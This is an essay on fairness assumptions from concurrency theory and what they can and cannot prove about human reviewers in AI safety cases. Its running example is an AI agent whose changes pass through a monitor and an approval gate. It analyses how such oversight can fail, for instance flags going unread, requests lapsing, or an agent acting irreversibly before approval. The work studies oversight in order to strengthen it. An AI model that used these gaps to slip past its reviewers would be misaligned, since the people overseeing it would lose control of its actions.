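# Fairness assumptions about human overseers in AI safety arguments

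## Safety cases, human overseers and two kinds of guarantee

A fairness assumption is, roughly, the premise that whatever remains possible in a system will eventually happen. The idea comes from concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies systems whose parts run side by side. Researchers there use it to prove that a program waiting for its turn will get one. Arguments for the safety of AI systems often make a similar assumption about a person, that someone will answer the request, read the log or press the button. "Fairness" in this sense has nothing to do with the equal treatment of people. The theory's founders wrote about programs, so conclusions about human overseers are inferences from their definitions and theorems rather than published findings.

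Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) propose changes to the company's software. A second program, the monitor, reads each change and flags the doubtful ones. A staff member reviews the flags and reverses any change that turns out to be harmful. The company concludes that no harmful change lasts.

Even if the monitor flags every harmful change and the reviewer recognises every harmful change she looks at, the conclusion does not follow. "A member of staff reviews the flags" describes her job, but the argument depends on what she actually does. She may be on leave, busy with another project, or four hundred flags behind, in which case a harmful change stays in the software even though it was correctly flagged. The company is assuming, without stating it, that she eventually reviews every flag.

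### Safety cases

Engineers would present such an argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator argues that the plant meets them. The offshore oil, rail and high-rise housing sectors adopted it later, each after its own disasters. The paper also reports critics' complaint that safety cases lack robust evidence of their effectiveness.

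*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. For the software company, the claim is that no harmful change lasts, and the evidence might be the monitor's score on a set of changes already known to be harmful. That score doesn't establish the claim by itself, so the argument also relies on assumptions.

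Two proposals in 2024 applied safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and the scope includes assumptions, as conditions under which the case holds. The objective in its sample case is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The safeguards include an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a staff member. The evidence consists of a risk report, expert consultation, capability evaluations, red-team findings (the results of deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and a forecast. None of it concerns what the staff member does with a flag. This matters little in the sample case, which argues mainly that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe,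 but a case that relied on the safeguard would need evidence about the staff member's response.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) draw the boundary of the system more widely. Their "macrosystem" covers the models, the surrounding software and the people, including contractors who review flagged outputs. In one of their six steps, developers justify their assumptions about the deployment setting, for instance that companies with permission to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. The choice of boundary determines how the software company must account for its reviewer. If she is part of the system, the company has to argue that she does her part. Otherwise, it has to justify its reliance on her reviewing as an assumption about the environment.

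Safety engineers have since criticized the frontier-AI versions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that these borrow the name but omit much of the method. In established industries a safety case runs from early development to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a decision to deploy, on the ground that the developer can find nothing wrong at that point. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because of what engineers decided throughout development, and testing is one step among many. The objection applies most strongly to the premise about the reviewer. A developer can test a monitor before release, but no such test can establish whether anyone will still read its flags fourteen months later, because that depends on staffing and habit. Clymer and colleagues do recommend that auditors keep checking a case after deployment and revoke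 the certificate if new evidence undermines it, and such an audit might at least reveal that the flags are going unread.

### What overseers do, and when

An overseer is a person whose task is to review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring, the continuing observation of the system's behaviour and outputs, and intervening, which can mean correcting an output, halting a process or escalating a decision. In the paper's account, oversight is always deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to somebody and train them for it.

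The overseer can act before, during or after the AI system's own action, and the timing determines what happens if she does nothing. If the company requires approval beforehand, an approval gate blocks the change until a person approves it, so the change stays out of the software. If she monitors the agent while it works, the agent carries on. If she reviews the change afterwards, it is already in the software and stays there unless she reverses it. The company's argument, as first stated, relies on review afterwards.

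Researchers classify human oversight in slightly different ways. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) separates synchronous oversight, in which people watch in real time, from asynchronous oversight, in which they review logs periodically. It adds anticipatory oversight, in which people set the permitted actions before the system runs or between its cycles. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found similar practices among developers who use software agents. They set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and checked the result. Limits set in advance need no human reply while the agent runs, so they require no fairness assumption about replies.

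Requiring approval before an action lets an overseer prevent it, which later review cannot do, however diligent. If an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible action, the overseer is notified but has no control, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. It also recommends that a held action suspend only the steps that depend on its result, because stopping everything creates a bottleneck and tempts organisations to oversee less. An agent built this way can keep working on other steps indefinitely while one request waits.

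An overseer's response can be assessed on whether it comes, whether it comes in time, and whether it is right. Doing well on one of these does not guarantee doing well on the others. A reviewer who clicks "approve" two seconds after every request always responds quickly but provides no protection. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers missed inaccurate outputs or introduced errors and biases of their own. Sometimes the overseer cannot judge correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of someone who approves a high-level plan and has no way to catch a mistake in one low-level command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to verify the resulting arrangement. The theory of fairness covers only whether a response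 comes and, in its bounded form, whether it comes in time, so it cannot show that the response is right.

### States, steps and runs

Reasoning about whether a response comes requires a description of everything the system could do over time. Computer scientists build this description from states, which are snapshots of the system, and steps, which take the system from one state to the next. A run is a finite or infinite sequence of states and steps that represents one complete possible history.

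Suppose the software company installs an approval gate for flagged changes. A diagram of the new system has four states, named *working*, *request waiting*, *approved* and *stopped*. Every run starts in *working*, and an arrow loops from that state to itself for changes that the monitor lets through. When the monitor flags a change, the gate holds it, a request enters the reviewer's queue, and the system moves to *request waiting*. This state also has an arrow to itself, because the agent continues with work that does not depend on the held change. If the reviewer approves the change, the system moves to *approved*, then returns to *working* as the change goes into the software. If she rejects it, the system moves to *stopped* and the agent halts permanently.

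One run through the drawing keeps cycling from *working* to *request waiting* to *approved* and back to *working*. Another ends at *stopped*. (In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run that ends as one that repeats its final state forever, so that every run is an infinite sequence.) The drawing also permits a run that enters *request waiting* and never leaves. In this unanswered run, the agent does useful work the whole time and the gate works perfectly, but the reviewer never replies. The drawing doesn't mark this run as less likely than the others, because its arrows show only what can happen.

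### Safety properties and liveness properties

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two types of claim to prove about all the runs of a system. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. Lamport later wrote, in a note on the paper, that he "stole" both terms from Petri nets, another formalism for concurrent systems. "Safety" is narrower here than in "safety case", and a safety case may well depend on liveness properties.

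With the gate in place, the company might claim that no flagged change enters the software before the reviewer approves it, and that the agent makes no further change once she says no. Both are safety properties. Two liveness properties are that the reviewer eventually answers every request and that every harmful change already in the software is eventually removed.

Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. They treat a property *P* as a set of runs, namely those for which the claim is true. Write σ for an infinite run and σᵢ for its first *i* states. Then *P* is a safety property if

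∀σ: σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ *P*,

where β ranges over all infinite continuations. In words, whenever a run violates the property, there is a point in it after which no continuation could put things right. An investigator with the log could put a finger on the entry. *P* is a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ *P*,

where α ranges over all finite histories. However badly things have gone so far, some continuation would still make the claim true. A request may have waited for three years, and the log of those three years does not refute the claim that the reviewer will eventually answer it.

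Wording is a poor guide to whether a claim is a safety or a liveness property. "No harmful change lasts" is a liveness property despite the "no", because finding a harmful change in the software on any given day doesn't refute it, since the change may be removed the next day. "The reviewer answers every request within 24 hours" is a safety property, even though it promises something good, because a single request still unanswered after 24 hours refutes it. Without the deadline, the claim that the reviewer eventually answers every request is a liveness property.

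In ordinary speech, people often don't distinguish a promise to respond by a deadline from a promise to respond eventually. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, an essay on Hillel Wayne's website, gives the example of a message about brunch that arrives ten days late, and suggests counting such lateness as a liveness violation too. That is a reasonable shorthand for software design, but in a safety case it would hide a difference in the evidence required. Response times can show that a promise to respond within 24 hours was broken, but never that a promise to respond eventually was.

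Many promises about oversight mix the two types of guarantee. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed promise can always be split into the two. For example, if the promise is "a flagged change stays out until the reviewer decides, and she does decide", the gate can keep the change out, but whether a decision is made depends on the reviewer.

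In Lamport's first worked example, the safety property holds even if one participant does nothing. A producer process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most *b* of them, and a consumer process takes them out. Lamport proved that the number *n* of messages always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. He attached a condition to each point in the program and showed that if the condition holds before a step, the corresponding condition holds after it. The proof never requires the consumer to take a turn. Lamport allowed executions in which the same process moves every time, and remarked that one has to exclude them to prove liveness but that they make no difference to safety. The same reasoning applies if the messages are flagged changes and the consumer is the reviewer. If she never comes to work, the queue fills up to *b* and the agent can add nothing more, so the limit holds even though nobody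 has read any of the flags.

The same is true of the four-state drawing. A flagged change can enter the software only by the arrow out of *approved*, and only the reviewer's yes leads to *approved*, so no flagged change goes in without approval in any run, including the unanswered one. The claim that the reviewer eventually answers every request fails on the unanswered run. The company cannot fix this by checking the gate more carefully. It has to add a premise about the reviewer that excludes such runs. The two standard premises of this kind are weak fairness and strong fairness, which differ when the reviewer's availability comes and goes.

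## Weak and strong fairness, defined on a review queue

Engineers use fairness assumptions in two ways, as van Glabbeek and Höfner explain in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018). In a specification, the assumption requires whoever builds the system to ensure that only fair runs occur. In a verification, it is a premise about the existing system, and a proof that uses it guarantees nothing if the system behaves unfairly. The software company could use fairness in both ways. A clause in the reviewer's contract that obliges her to get to every request is a specification. A line in the safety case that relies on her doing so is a premise, which may be false even if her contract includes that clause.

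The definitions apply to the reviewer only if we treat her as part of the system, so that a review is one of the system's own steps. Steps that need someone outside the system require further assumptions.

### The two definitions

A fairness assumption applies to a task, which is a set of steps that the modeller groups together. For example, the task "the reviewer answers the request" contains two steps, one from *request waiting* to *approved* and one from *request waiting* to *stopped*. A task is enabled in a state if at least one of its steps can happen there, and it occurs when one of them happens. Weak fairness is the assumption that if a task is enabled in every state from some point on, it occurs infinitely often. Strong fairness is the assumption that if a task is enabled infinitely often, even with gaps in which it is disabled, it occurs infinitely often.

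Both have short formulas in temporal logic, which Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) proposed as a tool for reasoning about programs. The logic has two basic operators. F *p* ("finally *p*") is true at a point in a run if *p* holds then or at some later point. G *p* ("globally *p*") is true if *p* holds then and at every later point. Combined, they give GF *p* and FG *p*. GF *p* means that however far the run has gone, *p* will hold again, so *p* holds infinitely often. FG *p* means that from some point on, *p* always holds.

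Suppose *p* is "the office lights are on". If the lights go on every morning and off every evening forever, GF *p* is true and FG *p* is false. If somebody leaves them on for good one evening, both are true. Anything that always holds from some point on also holds infinitely often, so FG *p* implies GF *p*, but not the other way round.

For a task *T*, the two assumptions are

weak fairness: FG enabled(*T*) ⇒ GF occurs(*T*)

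strong fairness: GF enabled(*T*) ⇒ GF occurs(*T*).

Weak and strong fairness differ only in the condition on the left. The condition for strong fairness is easier to meet, so strong fairness applies to more runs and excludes more of them. Any run that satisfies strong fairness also satisfies weak fairness.

Although weak fairness is stated with "infinitely often", it requires at most one answer to a single request. This is easier to see in the equivalent form G(G enabled ⇒ F occurs), which means that at every point in the run, if the task stays enabled from then on, it eventually occurs. The two forms are equivalent because "G enabled ⇒ F occurs" means the same as "F not-enabled or F occurs", and putting G in front of that gives "GF not-enabled or GF occurs", the weak fairness formula. So weak fairness forbids only runs in which a task stays enabled from some point on and never occurs after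 that. Once the reviewer has answered request 17, answering it is no longer possible, and the assumption requires nothing more of her for that request.

In the four-state drawing, the reviewer is implicitly always at her desk. In the unanswered run, she is always able to answer the request once it arrives, but she never does. Weak fairness excludes that run, which is the only way a request could go unanswered forever in this drawing.

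Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi defined both notions in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (1981), calling weak fairness "justice" and strong fairness "fairness". They needed strong fairness because of semaphores, which are locks that let one process at a time into a protected part of a program. In their example, two processes share a lock. The second process keeps taking and releasing the lock forever, while the first waits. The first cannot enter whenever the second holds the lock, so its entry never stays enabled and the run counts as just. But the lock is free infinitely often, so strong fairness excludes the run.

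This difficulty doesn't arise in much of program verification. *On the Fairness of Schedulers*, a set of notes comparing published definitions, quotes recent work on languages in which a thread can always take a step unless it has finished or crashed. Weak fairness is enough for such threads, but not for people, who sleep and so can't always take a step.

### A reviewer who goes home at night

Suppose one request is waiting, and the reviewer arrives every morning and leaves every evening. Each day she could review the request but works on something else, and each night nobody is there to review it. This goes on forever.

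This run satisfies weak fairness even though the reviewer never opens the request. Weak fairness requires review only if it stays enabled from some point on, and in this run every point is followed by a night when review is impossible. Strong fairness excludes the run because review is enabled every day, and so infinitely often.

| Reviewer's availability while the request waits | FG enabled | GF enabled | Does weak fairness guarantee a review? | Does strong fairness? |
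|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at her desk | true | true | yes | yes |
| Away for a fortnight, then always at her desk | true | true | yes | yes |
| Home every night, back every morning | false | true | no | yes |
| Leaves for good, with no replacement | false | false | no | no |

The condition in weak fairness concerns only what happens from some point on, so a single long absence makes no difference, but short absences that recur forever prevent the condition from being met. Neither weak nor strong fairness sets a deadline. *Finitary Fairness* describes fairness as meaning that no process is ignored forever, and a review on the ten-thousandth morning satisfies that.

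The weak guarantee also depends on how finely the modeller divides the system into states. If the company's engineers model one state per working day and leave out the nights, review is enabled in every state and weak fairness guarantees it. If they add the nights, weak fairness no longer guarantees review, though the reviewer behaves exactly as before. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show the same effect by splitting a single action, a phone call, into looking up the number and then dialling it. After the split, a property that held under weak fairness no longer holds. They find that such splitting doesn't weaken strong fairness. Anyone who relies on weak fairness for a reviewer should therefore check that the model includes the breaks in her availability.

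Software can cause such breaks too. *Weak and Strong Fairness*, another essay on Hillel Wayne's website, describes a worker program that retries its job after each failure. Success is possible at the start of each attempt but impossible just after a failure. Even with weak fairness for both succeeding and retrying, the program may fail and retry forever. Similarly, if an approval request expires after an hour and the agent then files it again, weak fairness allows the request to expire every time.

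Assuming strong fairness would solve this, but the same essay treats weak fairness as the safer and more realistic assumption. Engineers sometimes give up a liveness property rather than build in the strong fairness it needs. According to the essay, Microsoft's thread scheduler makes it nearly certain that every thread gets its turn but doesn't guarantee it. Strong fairness is demanding because it applies no matter how short each opportunity is. If the reviewer is free for one second each morning, review is enabled infinitely often, and strong fairness requires her to use one of those seconds.

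### One reviewer and three queues

Van Glabbeek and Höfner built an example, in which a clerk serves customers at three windows, to show that weak fairness can be too weak for a realistic system and strong fairness too strong. In the version used here, a reviewer replaces the clerk and three queues of requests replace the windows. Queues 1 and 2 never run empty. Queue 3 is for two engineers who need one review each. An engineer who has waited a long time may withdraw his request and file it again later.

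This reviewer is always on duty. Each review takes two steps, opening a request and finishing it, and she cannot open a request while another is open.

If the reviewer only ever serves queue 1, she alternates between being free and being busy. She can open a request from queue 2 only when she is free, so her work on queue 1 interrupts her availability for queue 2, just as the nights did. Opening a request from queue 2 is therefore never continuously enabled, and weak fairness does not require her to do it. The requests in queue 2 wait forever, although she is at work the whole time.

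Strong fairness excludes this run because she is free infinitely often and queue 2 always has a request waiting. It also protects queue 3. If there are infinitely many moments when she is free and a request is waiting there, she must eventually serve that queue, even if the engineers keep withdrawing and refiling their requests.

A manager might think that taking the queues in turn would satisfy this requirement. Under a round-robin procedure, the reviewer takes one request from queue 1, one from queue 2 and one from queue 3, skips any queue that is empty, and starts again. But suppose that the engineers' timing is as unlucky as it could be:

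| Stage | Reviewer | Queue 3 | Could she open a request from queue 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | busy with a request from queue 1 | a request arrives | no, she is busy |
| B | free, with queue 2 next in turn | the request is waiting | yes |
| C | busy with a request from queue 2 | the engineer withdraws the request | no, she is busy |
| D | free, with queue 3 next in turn | empty | no, there is nothing to open |

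After stage D she skips queue 3 and goes back to queue 1, another request arrives in queue 3, and the cycle repeats. Stage B recurs infinitely often, so opening a request from queue 3 is enabled infinitely often but never happens. Round-robin service therefore violates strong fairness. Waiting at queue 3 until a request arrived would not help either, because once she had dealt with both engineers' requests, she would wait there forever and stop serving the other two queues.

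David Park, quoted by van Glabbeek and Höfner, gives a procedure that does satisfy strong fairness. The reviewer keeps a list of the queues. Each time she is free, she serves the first queue on the list that has a request waiting, then moves that queue to the end. If the list starts as 1, 2, 3 under the unlucky timing, she first serves queue 1, and the list becomes 2, 3, 1. At stage B she serves queue 2, and it becomes 3, 1, 2. At stage D queue 3 is empty, so she serves queue 1, and the list becomes 3, 2, 1. The next time she reaches stage B, queue 3 is first on the list and has a request waiting, so she serves it.

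Park found the amount of memory this requires "disquieting", and Fischer and Paterson confirmed in 1983 that it is unavoidable. As van Glabbeek and Höfner report the result, any strongly fair procedure for *n* queues needs at least *n*! memory states, where *n*! is the number of ways to order *n* things. A weakly fair procedure needs only *n*. With round-robin service, the reviewer has to remember only which queue is next, but with Park's list she has to remember the order of all the queues. For ten queues, round-robin service has ten possible states and Park's list has 3,628,800.

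The number of states is less of a problem for an office than for a processor designer. A card listing ten queue names in order records which of the 3,628,800 states the reviewer is in, and ordinary ticketing software could keep such a list for four hundred requests. The memory requirement explains why language designers hesitated to promise strong fairness, but it isn't a good reason to doubt a human reviewer. A better reason is that she might not follow the list.

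Reviewers also switch between several half-finished reviews. Lang and Sivilotti proved in *On the Impossibility of Maximal Scheduling for Strong Fairness with Interleaving* that when tasks can overlap like this, no algorithm can produce every strongly fair schedule. So any strongly fair procedure a company writes for such a reviewer will leave out some strongly fair ways of working.

### Strong weak fairness

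One could also conclude that round-robin service is good enough. An engineer who always withdraws his request just before his turn has only himself to blame, as van Glabbeek and Höfner remark of the corresponding customer. On this view, the manager needs an assumption that protects queue 2 without requiring the reviewer to catch every brief appearance of a request in queue 3.

*On the temporal analysis of fairness* (Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues, 1980), which predates the standard definitions, proposed two principles. Under "response to insistence", a request that holds permanently eventually gets a response. Under "response to persistence", a request only has to recur infinitely often to eventually get one. The formulas have the same shape as those for weak and strong fairness, but the request can be any condition the modeller chooses. Weak fairness is the special case of response to insistence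 in which that condition is "the task is enabled".

The condition can instead be "a request is waiting in queue 2". This condition holds continuously while the reviewer is busy with queue 1, so response to insistence requires her to serve queue 2. If queue 3 keeps emptying, the corresponding condition keeps failing, and the assumption does not require her to serve queue 3. Round-robin service satisfies the assumption and needs only *n* memory states.

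Response to insistence has a defect, however. It requires a response even when no response can ever happen again. If one review could drag on forever, the requests in the other queues would wait permanently and the reviewer would never be free to open them. Van Glabbeek and Höfner repair this by adding the condition from strong fairness, and they call the result strong weak fairness. If a request holds without a break from some point on, and the response is enabled infinitely often, then the response occurs. As a formula:

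FG requested(*T*) ∧ GF enabled(*T*) ⇒ GF occurs(*T*).

They compare some twenty notions of progress and fairness and mark only strong weak fairness as useful for queues. It also suits the reviewer who goes home at night. The request for her review stays in the queue without a break, and review becomes possible every morning, so strong weak fairness guarantees the review, which weak fairness did not.

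Weak fairness does not guarantee an answer to a request that expires each hour and has to be filed again, because each expiry interrupts the request. A company can therefore change which assumption it needs by changing its software. Weak fairness is enough if requests stay in the queue until someone answers them, but if they lapse, the safety case needs strong fairness. Even a reviewer who conscientiously takes the queues in turn may fail to satisfy strong fairness.

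### What counts as a task

So far, the task has been to answer a request or to serve a queue. How the task is defined matters as much as whether fairness is weak or strong. In *Appraising Fairness in Languages for Distributed Programming*, Apt, Francez and Katz describe fairness in general as the statement that a choice which is possible sufficiently often is taken sufficiently often. They note that different meanings of "choice", "possible" and "sufficiently often" give different notions of fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner classify six standard ways of dividing a system into tasks, each with a weak and a strong version, for a total of twelve notions.

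At one extreme, the task is "the system takes some step". The unanswered run satisfies both weak and strong fairness for this task because the agent keeps working. Wayne's essay gives the example of a clock that can either tick or break. If fairness requires only that the clock take some step, the clock never has to break, because it can tick every time.

A narrower task is "the reviewer reviews something". *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 1998) gives the general form: if any of the actions *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ is enabled infinitely often, then one of them must eventually happen. Suppose new requests never stop arriving and a reviewer always takes the newest one. She performs infinitely many reviews, which satisfies this assumption, but she never reviews the first request she passed over. Making each queue a separate task helps only partly, since she could serve every queue and still take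 the newest request in each.

To guarantee that the reviewer answers request 17, the company has to make answering it a separate task, and do the same for every other request. Suppose request 17 arrives and she never answers it. It cannot lapse or be withdrawn, so it is waiting from then on. She finishes every review she starts and comes back every morning, so she is free to open it infinitely often. By strong fairness for request 17, she answers it, which contradicts the supposition. The proof uses fairness only in this last step, so the company must establish separately that requests don't lapse, that reviews come to an end and that she keeps coming back.

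The difference is easy to miss in a safety case. "Our staff complete two hundred reviews a week" is evidence that reviews happen, but it doesn't support the claim that any particular flag gets an answer, because it would be just as true of the reviewer who takes the newest request first.

Some ways of grouping steps count the wrong steps toward fairness. In the three-queue example, fairness of components would define the task as "queue 3 takes part in some step", and an engineer withdrawing his request is such a step. Van Glabbeek and Höfner note that if the length of queue 3 alternates between two and one as the engineers withdraw and refile, the queue has had its fair share by this standard, though no one has reviewed anything in it.

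Dividing the system too finely causes the opposite problem. If every arrow in the four-state drawing is a separate task with strong fairness, a run that goes on forever without reaching *stopped* must pass through *request waiting* infinitely often, because strong fairness applies to the flagging arrow too. The reviewer could reject the change each time, so strong fairness requires her to reject one eventually, which halts the agent permanently. The assumption was meant to guarantee only that she answers, but it implies that the agent will be halted however good its changes are. Grouping approval and rejection into one task, "she answers", avoids this.

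Current tools let the modeller choose where fairness applies. In PACT, the hardware language of *A Type System for Communication-Safe Hardware Design* (2026), a designer can tag a choice as fair, which leaves only the runs in which both branches occur infinitely often or neither does. That tag would be wrong for the reviewer's decision, since it would exclude a run in which she approves infinitely many good changes and rejects none. *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2026) also has the modeller name the steps that must be fair, and proves claims of the form G(*p* ⇒ F *q*), meaning that whenever *p* holds, *q* follows eventually. "Whenever request 17 is waiting, the reviewer eventually answers it" has this form. It makes sense for the company to assume fairness for her answers and for nothing the agent does, since the safety case doesn't need the monitor to flag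 another change.

### Feasibility

An assumption about the reviewer could also require something that events have already made impossible. Apt and colleagues call a fairness notion feasible if every finite history of the system can continue in a way that satisfies it. Lamport uses the name machine closure for the same condition. Write *S* for the safety property that describes which runs the system can produce, and *L* for the assumption. Then *L* is feasible if

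∀α satisfying *S* ∃β: αβ satisfies both *S* and *L*,

where α ranges over finite histories and β over infinite continuations. Alpern and Schneider's definition of a liveness property looks similar but allows any continuation at all. Feasibility allows only continuations that the system itself can produce.

Apt and colleagues require feasibility because a scheduler, the component that decides which process moves next, chooses one step at a time and can't predict what comes next. If a seemingly harmless early choice could make the assumption unsatisfiable, no scheduler could be sure of meeting it. Lamport goes further and defines fairness as feasibility. A liveness property counts as a fairness property for a given system only if the system can never "paint itself into a corner". The same argument applies to a human reviewer. She doesn't know what next year's requests will be, so an assumption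 she could breach today without being able to tell is not a reasonable description of diligence.

Apt and colleagues give an example of a plausible rule that fails the test. It requires that all choices which are possible infinitely often be taken equally often. An office that handles one request a day might have a general reviewer who is in every day and a specialist who comes every third day. Both are available infinitely often, so the rule requires them to handle equal shares of the requests. But the specialist can handle at most a third, so no run satisfies the rule.

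The rule "she performs infinitely many reviews" also fails, because it applies whether or not there is anything to review. Lehmann and colleagues' first notion, impartiality, was unconditional in this way, and they moved on to justice because impartiality gave absurd results for a process that had already finished its work. In the four-state drawing, the agent halts when the reviewer rejects a change. No further request ever arrives, so she cannot satisfy the rule. Weak and strong fairness avoid this problem because they apply only when a review is possible often enough.

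Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that weak and strong fairness are feasible for any system in which at most countably many tasks are enabled in each state, meaning that the tasks could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their proof gives a procedure for extending any history into a fair run. One lists the enabled tasks, adds new ones as they appear, and at every step carries out the earliest listed task that is possible at that moment and crosses it off. Only finitely many tasks are ahead of any given task on the list, so a task that keeps becoming possible is eventually carried out. A reviewer with three years of unanswered requests could therefore start tomorrow and still produce a strongly fair run, though feasibility is no evidence that she will.

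Feasibility also limits what any fairness assumption can prove. Suppose the drawing includes a step in which the reviewer resigns and nobody replaces her. If she resigns while a request is waiting, no continuation contains an answer. Response to insistence still requires one, so it is not feasible for this system. Strong weak fairness is feasible, but only because it requires nothing once review is impossible.

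A stronger fairness assumption wouldn't help. Full fairness, the strongest that van Glabbeek and Höfner consider conceivable, guarantees a good outcome exactly when that outcome remains reachable from every state the system can get into. *Fair Termination of Asynchronous Binary Sessions* (2025) adopts full fairness for programs that exchange messages. Under this assumption, one can prove that a program terminates in every fair run by showing that it never reaches a state from which it can no longer terminate. The resignation creates a similar state for the waiting request, which can no longer be answered. To guarantee that someone eventually answers, the company has to change the system so that a replacement can always take over the queue.

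## A human reply as an action the system cannot force

Weak and strong fairness can guarantee a review only if the review is one of the system's own steps. That condition holds for a processor, which executes whatever instruction comes next, but a human reviewer decides whether to open a request, and the agent that sent it cannot force her to. Concurrency theorists handle this difference by separating the steps a system controls from those that need someone else's cooperation, and by using two assumptions weaker than fairness, called progress and justness.

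### A croissant in Paris

In *Justness* (2019), van Glabbeek models Cateline eating a croissant in Paris. The model has two states, before and after she eats it, and one step between them. A run could stay in the first state forever. The progress assumption excludes this run by requiring that a system eventually take a step whenever one is possible. According to van Glabbeek and Höfner, no interesting liveness property holds without this assumption, and most authors make it without saying so.

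Anyone who adopts even this modest assumption is also assuming, as van Glabbeek points out, that Cateline wants the croissant and won't choose to leave it uneaten forever. If that is doubtful, her behaviour needs a different model.

Progress also concerns only the system as a whole. Suppose the model includes Alice and Bob, who telephone each other in London without end. Their calls keep the system taking steps, so a run in which Cateline never eats satisfies progress, even though nothing in London prevents her from eating. Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose justness to exclude this run. Justness treats the system as a set of components that run alongside each other, here the people. Once a step is enabled, at least one of the components it depends on must eventually take part in some step.

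Write comp(*t*) for the set of components that take part in step *t*. In the simplest version of the definition, a run is just if, whenever a step *t* is enabled at some point, a step *u* occurs after that point with

comp(*t*) ∩ comp(*u*) ≠ ∅.

The step *u* may be *t* itself. Eating the croissant involves only Cateline, and each call involves only Alice and Bob, so calls alone can never meet the condition. Cateline has to act, and in this model she can only eat. Fairness applies only if a step stays enabled or keeps becoming enabled, but justness applies as soon as the step has been enabled once.

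### Bob calls Alice

In another of van Glabbeek and Höfner's examples, Bob keeps calling Alice until she answers. At every moment she can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Because she can always answer, weak fairness and every other standard notion of fairness in their survey imply that she eventually does. But Alice may not want to talk to Bob, perhaps because she has broken up with him, and then he can call forever without success.

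Justness doesn't lead to this mistake. An answered call involves both Alice and Bob, so when Alice eats an apple, one of them has taken part in a step, which is all justness requires.

The software company's agent corresponds to Bob and the reviewer to Alice. The agent's approval requests and reminders correspond to Bob's calls, and the reviewer's other work corresponds to the apple. The model has the same structure, with a loop in which the reviewer does something else and an exit in which she answers. The proof that she answers is therefore the same as the proof that Alice picks up the phone, and no better. It uses no information about the reviewer's workload, her opinion of the agent or whether she reads her reminders.

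The example differs from the reviewer's case in two ways. Alice owes Bob nothing, whereas the company pays the reviewer to answer. Bob also wants Alice in particular, while the agent needs an answer from anyone with the authority to give one, so the company can appoint a second reviewer. Both facts about the company are reasons to expect a reply, but the model leaves them out, so the fairness proof would work just as well for a reviewer whom nobody pays or supervises.

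### Blocking actions

A reactive system interacts with its environment while it runs. An action is blocking if it needs the environment's cooperation, and non-blocking if the system controls it entirely. For example, if the café can run out of croissants, eating one is a blocking action, and progress no longer guarantees that Cateline eats.

*Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (Spronck, Luttik and Willemse, 2024) uses a coffee machine as its example. A customer orders, pays by card or in cash, and gets coffee. Ordering is a blocking action unless the modeller assumes that there will always be another customer. To allow for a broken machine, the modeller can make brewing a blocking action too. In one run, the customer switches between card and cash forever and never pays. The paper treats this run as a spurious counterexample because it reveals a problem with the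 customer and little about the machine. Setting the run aside is sensible when checking a coffee machine, but a safety case that relies on the reviewer can't set aside her failure to answer, because her answer is one of the safeguards.

Sending a request is non-blocking for the company's agent. It resembles a broadcast, which van Glabbeek and Höfner count as non-blocking because it happens whether or not anyone receives it. Approval and rejection are blocking because they need the reviewer to act. An assumption about the software can therefore guarantee that the request is sent, but not that the reviewer will answer.

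If the model includes blocking actions, progress allows a run to end in any state where every possible step is blocking. Suppose the agent stops all other work while it waits. Then the only steps out of *request waiting* are the overseer's approval and rejection, which are both blocking, so the run may end there. If both steps were non-blocking, progress alone would guarantee an answer.

Fairness can't supply the answer either. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's treatment of reactive systems, a task counts as enabled only in states where one of its non-blocking steps is possible. Let *T* be the task "she answers request 17". Both of its steps are blocking, so enabled(*T*) is false in every state, and the fairness formulas become

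weak fairness: FG false ⇒ GF occurs(*T*)

strong fairness: GF false ⇒ GF occurs(*T*).

An implication with a false condition is true, so both formulas hold in every run, including the unanswered one. Full fairness doesn't help, because in a reactive system it guarantees an outcome only if the system can reach it from every reachable state through non-blocking steps alone. Van Glabbeek and Höfner note that if an outcome fails this test, no feasible fairness assumption ensures it. Spronck and colleagues explain that such definitions don't treat a run as unrealistic merely because a blocking action never happens in it, since nobody can assume that the environment will cooperate.

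| Assumption | Does Cateline eat while the others telephone? | Does Alice answer Bob, if her answer is non-blocking? | Does the reviewer answer, if her reply is blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | no | no | no |
| Justness | yes | no | no |
| Weak fairness | yes | yes | no |
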